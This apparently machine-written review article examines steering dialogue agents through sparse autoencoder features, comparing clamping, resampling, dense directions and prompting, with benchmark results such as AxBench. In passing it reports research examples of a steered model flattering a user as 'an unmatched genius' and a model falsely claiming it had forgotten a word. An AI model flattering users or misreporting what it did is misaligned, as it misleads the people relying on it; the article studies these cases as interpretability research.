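# Using interpretable sparse features to control sentiment, intent and discourse in dialogue agents

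## Dialogue agents and sparse features

A dialogue agent is a language model that converses with a user over one or more turns, where a turn is a single message from either of them. People usually control how such an agent behaves by writing instructions into its prompt or by training it further. A newer approach is to change the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it produces each word of a reply. Researchers can break these lists down into *sparse features*, each of which seems to stand for one nameable thing, such as anger, a question or the Golden Gate Bridge. If one feature stands for cheerfulness, raising it while the model writes should make the reply more cheerful. Some researchers propose to control the emotion, intent and discourse of dialogue agents in this way. Others argue that a good prompt or a simpler edit to the same numbers works just as well.

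*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to 2022 and 2023, when groups at OpenAI and Anthropic tried to understand language models one neuron at a time. Late in 2023, researchers extracted sparse features from small models. In 2024, Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI with GPT-4, both large commercial models. Work on open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 followed.

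### What there is to control

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "My parcel was due on Monday. Is anyone even looking into this?", and the shop's agent replies, "I'm so sorry about the wait. Could you give me the order number so I can trace it?"

The sentiment of the reply is its emotional tone, here warm and apologetic. "Order number? I can't trace it without one" would ask for the same thing coldly, so the sentiment can change without changing the request.

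Intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve with a message, as distinct from its literal content. "Yes" would fully answer the customer's literal question, but it would miss that the customer presumably wants the parcel found, or perhaps a refund. Editing the agent can change its internal representation of the user's intent, and through that its reply, but not the intent itself, so "controlling" a user's intent is an awkward phrase.

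A conversational move, also called a dialogue act, is the function of an utterance in a conversation, such as asking, checking or acknowledging. The agent above makes two moves, an apology and a request for information. Discourse structure is the way sentences and turns relate to each other. In the agent's reply, "so that I can trace it" gives the reason for the request, and the request responds to the customer's question without answering it. An equally warm agent could have made a different move, such as reporting that the parcel had just left the depot.

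Sentiment and dialogue moves are distinct in principle, but the same word can signal both. *Dialogue Act Tagging with Transformation-Based Learning* (1998) describes a method that recognises moves partly by whether the speaker has just changed and partly by cues, which are strings of one to three words that tend to occur with only a few kinds of move. "Sorry" would be a good cue for an apology, but it also makes a reply sound kinder. If an edit makes an agent say "sorry" more often, a researcher who only counts the word cannot tell whether the sentiment or the move has changed.

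### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the model's input to its output. Information flows only forward through the text. In the paper's example, "The bar is made of metal", the activation for "bar" cannot reflect which kind of bar is meant, because the words that make this clear come later. In the parcel exchange, the activations for "My parcel" contain no information about the question that follows, but those at the end of the customer's message can reflect the whole message. Editing the activation at one token can therefore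 affect every later token, including every word of the reply.

Early results suggested that a single neuron, one numerical unit inside a layer, is an unreliable way to control a trait such as cheerfulness. Shu and colleagues cite a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so increasing its activation to make dialogue livelier would be risky. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are a poor unit for human understanding and turned to learned features instead.

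The usual explanation for such mixtures combines two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that the model uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones, so a model can store a great many concepts with only slight interference between them. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

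Work from late 2026 finds individual neurons more interpretable than earlier work did. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some mix several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, grant that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but report that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These findings weaken the original motive for extracting sparse features, but do not settle whether features work well for controlling a model.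 Features also differ from individual neurons, since for 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool that extracts the features is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary, and back. Researchers train it on activations collected from a finished language model, whose own weights they leave alone. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z:

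z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary and is much longer than x. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, a list as long as x itself, and c is another learned offset. A sparse feature is thus one entry in the dictionary, with a strength, which is usually zero, and a direction, which stays the same for every text. Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over millions of activations:

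loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total strength of the features. The penalty favors rebuilding each activation from a few well-chosen directions. With no penalty, as Shu and colleagues explain, the SAE could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. If λ is too high, the copy loses information.

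Training can also lower the penalty without changing the copy by making every strength tiny and every direction correspondingly long. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths for each token.

The SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find. Afterwards, someone inspects each feature and gives it a short description, called the feature label, usually based on the texts that activate it most. A label such as "cheerful" is therefore an interpretation of the feature.

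Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a given token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. As much as a third of the variance may therefore lie outside the features. Higher scores can be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside it. When they repeated the training on GPT-2 from another random start, about 47 of the 50 features ranked most important did not reappear. This is one reason researchers dispute whether features are real units of a model's computation.

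### Clamping

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Clamping is steering by fixing one sparse feature at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the procedure that Templeton and colleagues set out. They encode the activation x with the SAE to get the feature strengths z, decode z to get the copy x̂, and record the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. They then set one entry of z to the chosen value, decode again, add e back, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

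A toy case shows what this amounts to. Let the activation have only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and let the SAE have three features and no offset c. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and, on this token, a strength of 1.8. Feature 2 has the label "cheerful", the direction (0, 1) and a strength of 0.9. Feature 3 is inactive and contributes nothing. The copy is

x̂ = 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.9)

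and the error is (0.2, 0.1). The strengths fall a little short of 2 and 1; a sparsity penalty tends to have this effect in real SAEs too, since it rewards smaller values. Now clamp "cheerful" to 4. Decoding gives (1.8, 4), and adding the error back gives (2, 4.1).

There is a quicker way to the same answer. The clamp raised the strength of feature 2 by 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, and the activation moved by exactly 3.1 times the direction of feature 2. In general, if α is the new value of feature *i*,

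x′ = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping a feature while keeping the reconstruction error is the same as adding a multiple of one fixed direction, and the encoder matters only because it determines the multiple. Clamping brings the feature to the same level on every token, so the amount added varies, whereas adding a constant vector changes every token by the same amount. For example, clamping "cheerful" to 4 adds 0.5 on a token where it was 3.5 and subtracts 2 where it was 6.

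Without the error term, the edited activation would be (1.8, 4), so the first number would drop from 2 to 1.8 even though nobody changed feature 1. In a real model, the error can be a sizeable share of the activation. Studies that steer with an SAE feature can differ in how they edit the activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) passes on the decoded activation without the error, and raises the feature by a multiple of the strongest feature's value instead of setting it to a fixed value. With a multiple of 1, this method would raise "cheerful" from 0.9 to 2.7 and give (1.8, 2.7).

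Suppose feature 3 is labelled "apologetic" and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Clamping it from 0 to 1 gives (2.6, 1.8), which moves the activation 0.8 along the "cheerful" direction, even though the strength of "cheerful" in z hasn't changed. Some overlap is unavoidable here because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. The overlaps in a real model are mostly far smaller, but clamping one feature can still shift the activation along another's direction.

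The steering strength is the size of the change to the activation, and researchers have to find a workable value by trial. Templeton and colleagues measure clamped values in multiples of the highest value a feature reached on the SAE's training texts. They typically try values between −10 and 10, although the encoder never produces negative ones. Clamped to ten times its maximum, a Golden Gate Bridge feature led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically breaks down and may repeat one token indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the natural range to get interesting results, and suspect that this is because related features normally rise together while a clamp moves just one. Jørgensen and Hansen try raw values from 100 to 575 and choose the best one for each feature separately, so strengths from different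 papers are not directly comparable. Both groups apply the clamp at every token, which in the parcel exchange would include the customer's words as well as the reply.

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), which applies an SAE to emotion, notes that changes in the features produce roughly linear changes in the reconstructed activation. Later layers are nonlinear, so doubling the value at which a feature is clamped does not necessarily make the agent's reply twice as cheerful.

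### Dense directions

Researchers can also obtain a direction for cheerfulness without any SAE. They collect examples with the property and examples without it, record the activations for both, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation of cheerful examples) − (mean activation of neutral examples)

A dense direction is a single vector, v, that represents a concept and is computed from labelled examples. Steering with it means adding a multiple of v to the activation. Suppose two cheerful replies have the activations (2, 3) and (1, 5), and two neutral ones have (1, 1) and (2, 0). The means are (1.5, 4) and (1.5, 0.5), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (0, 3.5). Adding v to the toy activation (2, 1) gives (2, 4.5), which is close to the result of clamping. Once the vector is known, the two methods are nearly the same operation, and they differ mainly in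 where the vector comes from.

The difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets of examples, intended or not. If the cheerful replies were also longer, and length affected the first number, v might be (1, 3.5), and steering with it would make replies both more cheerful and longer. Templeton and colleagues built such vectors from activations at the last token of a few examples, and tried to choose negative examples that would control for such confounds.

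Finding a dense direction requires labelled data and a concept chosen in advance. An SAE can be trained without either and may reveal features nobody would have thought to look for, but training it takes a lot of compute, and its dictionary may lack the desired concept. Published benchmarks give conflicting results on which method steers better.

### Resampling

In clamping, the experimenter chooses the feature's value and may pick one the model would never produce. In resampling, the experimenter replaces the value with one drawn from another context or label, and the model generates the reply again. For example, if "cheerful" has a strength of 2.3 in the agent's answer to a satisfied customer, the experimenter replaces 0.9 with 2.3, and the toy activation becomes (2, 2.4).

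The idea comes from a broader technique, the interchange intervention, which sets part of a model's activations to the values they would have had on a different input. *pyvene* (2024), which presents a software library for such experiments, gives the example of running a model on "The capital of Spain is" with some of the activations from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts towards Rome, the substituted activations carry information about the country.

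*The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares four replacement values: zero, the average value, random noise, and a value from another input. Zero is the simplest, but the network usually doesn't encounter it in normal operation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) raises the same objection to zeros and noise, and prefers average or resampled values because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. Average and resampled values also remove only the information that varies across the texts they are drawn from. If those texts are other customer-service replies, the edit removes what distinguishes this reply and keeps what all such replies share. The experimenter can therefore hold a nuisance factor such as length steady by drawing only on replies of similar length.

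Averaging and resampling can give quite different results. If a feature has a strength of 0 in half of all replies and 6 in the other half, averaging sets it to 3, a value it never has. Resampling sets it to 0 on some runs and 6 on others, then averages the effects on the replies.

Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum activation may transform a dialogue agent's reply, even if resampling the feature makes no visible difference. Such a feature can force a change of tone without having much effect on the tone of the agent's ordinary replies.

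### Reading a property and causing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record activations at the end of many customers' messages and train a probe to separate people who want a refund from people who want their parcel. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about intent, but this doesn't show that the agent's reply depends on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used again.

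*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input. Its output is the second of these values. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first intermediate value recovers the sum of the first two inputs perfectly, but changing that value from 5 to 100 leaves the output at 9.

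*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this gap between what a probe finds and what the model uses as a main limitation of probing, and reviews attempts to close it by intervening on the activations. One study of subject-verb agreement concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Another repeatedly trained probes for a grammatical property and removed the directions they found, and concluded that probes do not always find such features.

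An SAE can be used both to detect concepts and to steer a model. Jørgensen and Hansen regard it as a set of linear probes without known labels, which is a fair description of the encoder, the part that detects. Steering uses the decoder's directions, and a feature that detects something well may be bad at producing it. Arad and colleagues give two examples from the Gemma 2 models. One feature in an early layer activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as though continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer, whose direction favours the word "hair", scored zero on their measure of detection, but steering with it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Features in their samples rarely did both well. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe what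 it detects. A feature labelled "apology" may therefore activate on apologies in customers' messages without making the agent more apologetic.

A model can also contain information that it could use but largely doesn't. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines language models that take speech as input, for which tone of voice can signal an emotion or turn a statement into a question. These models underused such signals in their answers, even though their activations contained them. Editing the residual stream led the models to use these signals. Editing a small set of sparse features did too, and it recovered the right answer in 17 of the 18 conditions the study counts as clean. Some of those features tracked the energy of the voice on the emotion tests, as expected, but the match with intonation was weak for questions.

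## The case for controlling a dialogue agent through named sparse features

Supporters of sparse features hope for more precise control than prompts or further training can give. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the 2024 announcement of a public demo, calls clamping "a precise, surgical change". It contrasts this with a prompt, which adds text to every input, and with fine-tuning, which uses more training data to make "a new black box". The case comes down to five claims:

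1. People can inspect a feature before they use it.
2. Changing the feature affects little else.
3. Features combine, so one edit can make an agent both warm and inquisitive.
4. An operator can raise or lower a feature by degrees.
5. Training without labels turns up controls that nobody thought to look for.

The idea is older than SAEs, and so is some of the evidence.

### From the sentiment neuron to Golden Gate Claude

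Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent language model to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. They then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. It produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" at 1 and "A waste of time and money." at −1.

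The evidence for control was about a dozen sample reviews, with no reported success rate. All the negative samples contained complaints, but some also contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The unit was also an ordinary neuron, and nothing guaranteed that another attribute, such as politeness, would have its own neuron.

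Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018) reached a similar idea through dialogue research in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*. In older dialogue systems, a designer listed the possible moves by hand, and the program chose one before wording its reply. Neural dialogue models dropped the list, so they left no readable record of the move. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to learn its own list from unlabelled conversations. In one setup, the network encoded every utterance as three symbols with five possible values each, which allowed 125 possible codes. For example, it encoded "How are you?" as 1-4-2.

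A policy network assigns a probability to each code, given the conversation so far. The system draws a code from these probabilities, and another network writes a reply to fit it. When a user asked where a friend lived, one version gave a probability of 0.34 to a code for giving a location and 0.22 to a code for giving information about the user. This is close to resampling in the literal sense, because the agent may make a different move if the system draws again. However, the codes aren't SAE features, because the dialogue model learned to write from them during its own training.

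In task-oriented conversations, 92–95% of replies carried the chosen code. In transcribed phone calls, the figure for one version was only 57%, or 61% after extra training to follow the code. The network that had defined the codes also judged the replies, so these figures don't show whether a person would recognise the move. To test that, Zhao and colleagues had experts name each code after reading five utterances, then asked crowd workers whether other utterances fitted the name. The workers said that about 71% did for one version and 75% for the other. The codes had little to do with emotion. On a 0-to-1 scale of how consistently each code matched a single human label, they scored 0.18 and 0.34 for dialogue acts in everyday conversations, and 0.09 and 0.12 for emotions.

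*Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models* (2018) also proposed learning discrete states without labels and argued that developers could easily modify such a model using their knowledge of the domain.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, brought discrete units to transformers, the design behind current dialogue agents. They fine-tuned each model to replace the activation at chosen points in every layer with the sum of the *k* most similar vectors from a learned codebook. Each vector, or code, is either on or off. Their first test used number sequences from an artificial system with 100 states. When they replaced one state's codes with another's, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. This is also a form of resampling, with replacement values that the model uses in other contexts.

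Tamkin and colleagues then tested a model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Activating eight football codes at every token raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. They counted a text as mentioning football if it contained any of a list of keywords, which included "league" and "trophy". Adding the codebook lowered the model's next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, level with an ordinary model of 160 million parameters. They changed only topics, and left sentiment, style and logical flow to future work.

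A concept bottleneck language model also has its units built in, but researchers choose the names before training. They list concepts, label examples of each, and train an intermediate layer to have one unit per concept, so that later layers work from those units. To get a warmer reply, an operator raises the unit called "warm" without having to search a dictionary of features or guess what one means. Tamkin and colleagues contrast this kind of supervision with their own codes, whose meanings emerge during training. The operator can control only the concepts that researchers thought to label, and a unit may also carry information beyond its named concept. Training the units into the model also means that researchers are interpreting a new network rather than the original one, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge for codebooks.

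Templeton and colleagues clamped SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet without changing its weights. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unedited model responded that the saying was old. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped to five times its maximum activation, the model called the user "an unmatched genius". With a feature for dialogue and assistants clamped to minus two times its maximum, it answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a person who was there to help. Each example is a single transcript. Templeton and colleagues aimed to show that features have the effects their labels suggest, and did not rigorously compare clamping with other steering methods.

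For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The demo showed that one feature can take over a conversation. It is weaker evidence that a feature can provide the narrower control a shop would want, such as making an agent kinder about late parcels without changing its other behavior.

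### What would support or refute each claim

The most intuitive of the five claims is that an operator can inspect a feature before changing the agent. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a page for a GPT-2 feature labelled "emotional and expressive dialogues in a conversational context". *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) sorts features by their meaning into relevant ones and noise. For the concept of a survival instinct, it classes a feature for uncertainty about survival as relevant and one for video games as noise.

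Templeton and colleagues inspected dense directions in the same way, building them from the examples that had led them to their features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. But they used only a handful of examples for each direction, and they leave open whether the features' advantage matters in practice.

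A fair test would have people read a feature's label and the texts that activate it most, then predict how clamping the feature will change replies they haven't seen. The claim gains support if they do better than people who have seen only the examples used to derive a dense direction. If they do no better, inspecting the feature provides little more than reassurance. Arad and colleagues found a gap between detecting a concept and steering with it, which gives some reason for worry.

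There is some direct evidence that sparse edits have fewer unwanted side effects than dense ones. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model, towards safe, fair and truthful answers, comparing sparse features with two kinds of dense direction. Every method increased grammatical errors, from 0.87 per hundred tokens to 0.95 with sparse features, and to 1.18 and 1.26 with dense directions. The sparse edits also scored highest on all three goals, so weaker steering doesn't explain their lower error rate.

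Checking grammar alone is a weak test of whether an edit changes "little else", though. A better test in the parcel exchange would be to make the reply warmer by the same amount with each method, then check whether the agent still asks for the order number, gets its facts right and writes at the same length. If the sparse edit disturbed these as much as a dense direction did, the claim would fail. The claim already looks doubtful for the sycophancy feature at five times its maximum, since the edit that added the praise also removed a true statement about the saying.

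Features combine cleanly if their effects add up. Let Δ(A) be the change in some measured property when a researcher edits feature A alone. Then for two features that don't interfere,

Δ(A and B) = Δ(A) + Δ(B)

Suppose the "warm" feature raises a reply's warmth rating by 2 points and the "asks a question" feature doesn't change it. Using both should raise the rating by 2 points, and the agent should ask questions as often as it does with the second feature alone. A large difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects would count against the claim that the effects add.

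He and colleagues report a partial test of whether sparse features combine better than dense directions. When they steered for safety, fairness and truthfulness at once, every method did worse than when it had a single goal. Sparse features lost less on fairness, where their score fell by 0.021, against 0.061 and 0.095 for the dense directions. They had no advantage on truthfulness, where their score fell by 0.040, against 0.040 and 0.032. Arad and colleagues, who steer with one feature at a time, call the way features combine or interfere an open challenge.

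A clamp accepts any number, but control is graded only if the replies change in step with that number. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that a single coefficient moves synthetic speech continuously towards a target emotion, while the content and the speaker's identity stay largely intact. To test for graded control in a dialogue agent, raters could score the cheerfulness of replies at ten or so clamped values. A steady rise over a usable range would support the claim. The claim would fail if the replies barely changed and then suddenly became gushing or incoherent.

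Tamkin and colleagues note that a higher feature value may mean that the text is more cheerful, or only that the model is more certain that it is cheerful. In the second case, turning the feature up needn't make the text more cheerful. Their on-off codes avoid this ambiguity, and users don't have to search for the right strength. But sentiment comes in degrees, and Tamkin and colleagues also worry that such codes can't express it well. They suggest that a model might use different codes for different levels.

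The clearest advantage of sparse features, in principle, is that they can be discovered without supervision. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, though a model of this kind cannot do so. They looked at which features were active just before the reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. They say they might not have predicted that this feature would be involved.

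Researchers have found unexpected conversational habits in the same way. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared replies from different models and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other frontier models. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on representations of sentences from 2,904 conversations and identified 128 themes in how people express empathy. Both used features to describe conversations, not change them. To count as a new control, a discovered feature would have to alter replies in fresh conversations and represent something that specialists had not listed. It should also reappear in an SAE trained from another random start, which most of the top features in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment did not.

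Sparse features can also take less work to find than dense directions. Templeton and colleagues point out that a researcher trains an SAE once and gets millions of features, after which a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find a suitable one. A dense direction may need a new dataset for every concept. However, Templeton and colleagues also think that extracting all of Sonnet's features with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

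### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to make the shop's agent warmer.

1. **Collect contrasting dialogues.** The researcher writes pairs that differ in warmth but match in topic, length and conversational move. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), which steers with dense directions, uses short exchanges in which Person A speaks and the text stops where Person B should answer. In its casual conversations, Person A discloses something personal and the correct continuation is an empathic one.

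2. **Rank the features.** The researcher runs both sets through the model and the SAE and compares the strengths. He and colleagues select a feature if its average is above zero on the positive examples and exactly zero on the negative ones. Strengths are never negative, so a single stray activation on a negative example rules a feature out. On the positive side, the formula lets a feature in even if it was active only once.

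3. **Check the effect on output.** The researcher amplifies each candidate separately and drops those that detect warmth without producing it. He and colleagues go straight from ranking to steering.

4. **Change the features.** He and colleagues set each selected feature to z + k·m, where z is its current strength, m is its average on the positive examples and k controls the steering strength. If "warm" stands at 0.9 and averages 2 on warm examples, k = 1 gives 2.9. Features for the opposite quality, such as "curt", go to zero. In resampling, the researcher would instead insert a value from an actual warm dialogue. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) leaves the choice of values to an optimisation procedure, which adjusts sparse features in the model's attention layers as it runs.

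5. **Regenerate.** The model answers the same customer message again, several times at each setting, because its replies also vary by chance.

6. **Measure.** Raters or classifiers score the warmth of the replies and everything that should have stayed the same.

Measurement also needs a control, since almost any push to the activations will change a reply. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) steers with a feature for discourse markers of surprise or acknowledgment, which activates on words such as "Oh!". It compares the effect on reasoning accuracy with that of 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each at twice its own maximum activation. In the shop, the same comparison would show whether the extra warmth came from the "warm" feature in particular.

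### How far researchers have tested this in dialogue

Prior work mostly covers only parts of the full proposal, which is to find features for emotion, intent and discourse in a dialogue agent and resample them. Zhao and colleagues sampled conversational moves and tested the result on three sets of dialogues, but they used small recurrent models and codes learned for the purpose. Tamkin and colleagues only suggest the approach for sentiment and logical flow. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) leaves chat models to future work.

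Work on emotion is the most advanced. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* edits emotion in agents with an SAE. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) identifies sparse features that affect which emotion a model recognises in a text, and amplifies those for emotions that the model represents weakly. It also learns a separate multiplier for each feature to improve overall recognition, and compares the result with example-based prompts and dense emotion vectors. Because this second paper deals with recognising emotion, an agent using its method could get better at noticing that a customer is upset and still answer coldly.

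*From Passive to Persuasive* comes closer to what an agent does in a conversation, since it targets empathy and negotiation, but it changes dense directions rather than sparse features. It also traced which tokens in its test exchanges influenced an empathic continuation. Nearly all the influence came from the last 15 tokens, and hardly any came from the system prompt at the start. For the shop's agent, the end of the customer's message would therefore be a sensible first place to look for features.

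## The case for prompts and dense directions instead

The shop could also make its agent warmer by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Acknowledge the customer's frustration and reply warmly." That takes a minute and needs no access to the model's activations, and anyone on the staff can read and change the instruction. Developers train chat models to follow this kind of request. On this view, a sparse feature is worth using only if it does something that a prompt can't.

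Even a team that wants to edit activations can do so without an SAE, by computing a dense direction from warm and neutral replies. To use a sparse feature, someone must first train an SAE on that model and label its features. If some of what makes a reply warm lies in the SAE's reconstruction error, no feature in the dictionary can control that part.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of controlling a model on the same tasks. It tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for these models. For each of the four layers, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia. They gave the methods that need training data 144 examples per concept, half expressing the concept and half ordinary replies. At the quoted price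 of less than $0.00006 per example, the data for one concept cost under a cent.

In the steering test, the model had to answer everyday requests while working the concept into its replies. There were ten requests for each concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every method that has one, chose the best on five requests and scored it on the other five. A language model acting as judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it addressed the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

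score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, turned up a "China" feature in Gemma and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It recommended sights in Beijing. The reply got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. Those ratings average 1, but their harmonic mean is 0, which seems right for a reply that doesn't help the user.

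The table gives each method's average score out of 2 and how often it beat the SAE feature on the same concept, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method | What it does | Score | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Puts an instruction about the concept before the request | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the model's weights | 0.676 | 88.8% |
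| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | Subtracts the average of ordinary examples from that of concept examples | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A | Adds the direction of the feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.157 | 48.8% |
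| LAT | Finds the main direction among differences between random pairs of examples | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | Finds the direction along which concept examples vary most | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Probe | Uses the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector that makes the concept examples more likely | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Full fine-tuning was expensive, so its figures cover only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

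Prompting outperformed the SAE features on both Gemma models, and by more on the larger one. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while the SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but it makes sense that a model that follows instructions better would gain more from a prompt.

The difference of means also beat the SAE features, though neither method worked well enough for a shop to use. A reply scores at least 1 unless one of its three ratings is zero. The SAE features averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of the replies steered with them must have scored zero. For the difference of means, at least 76% must have.

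Four of the six methods that compute a direction from examples did worse than the SAE, so dense directions as a group did not beat sparse features. Of the other two, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closer to fine-tuning. It trains its direction partly on how well the edited model produces the concept, whereas a difference of means only reflects how two sets of text differ. But the supervised steering vector is also trained on output and came last, so training on output doesn't guarantee success.

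Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The difference of means scored 0.942, while the SAE features scored 0.695, well below the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. Picking the feature that best separated the examples raised the SAE's score to 0.917, but steering with these features worked slightly worse than steering with the original ones.

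Cheap synthetic data weakens the argument that dense directions take more work to find than sparse features. Wu and colleagues released training data for all 16,000 concepts in their source list, along with dictionaries of dense directions trained on that data. The examples would cost less than $140, at under a cent per concept. The list came from SAE features, though, so the choice of what to control still depended on an SAE.

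### Choosing better features

Arad and colleagues blame the poor SAE scores partly on choosing features for what they detect, and instead score each feature by what it does to the output. First they pass the feature's direction through the model's final step, which converts activations into word predictions, and note the 20 tokens it favors most. Then they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with and without the feature strongly amplified, and measure how far the leading token among those 20 has risen. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary,

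output score = [(1 − r/V) × p] with the edit − [(1 − r/V) × p] without it

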